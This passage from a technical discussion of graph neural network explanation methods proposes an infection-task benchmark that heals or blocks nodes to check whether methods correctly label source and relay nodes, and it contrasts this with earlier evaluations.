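A method that builds its explanation from these same interventions would easily pass this test, so a fair comparison also needs nodes whose roles are known in advance, which the infection task could supply. Healing the infected node at the start of a unique shortest path should increase the predicted distance. The other nodes on the path are already healthy, so step 1 doesn't change them, but blocking their messages should also increase the predicted distance. Applying either step to a healthy node off the path should not change the predicted distance.

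The task would also avoid much of the trouble with unfamiliar graphs. Healing one node leaves a graph with 49 infected nodes instead of 50. The network used by He and colleagues sums its messages, so blocking a node's messages is the same as deleting its outgoing edges, which a random graph could easily have lacked.

He and colleagues checked only whether each search found the path. Di Mauro and colleagues came closer to step 2 by comparing deletion with suppression, but they tested edge rankings and did not blank node features. None of the evaluations described here applies both steps to nodes with known roles, so their results don't show how often current methods would label a source or a relay correctly.
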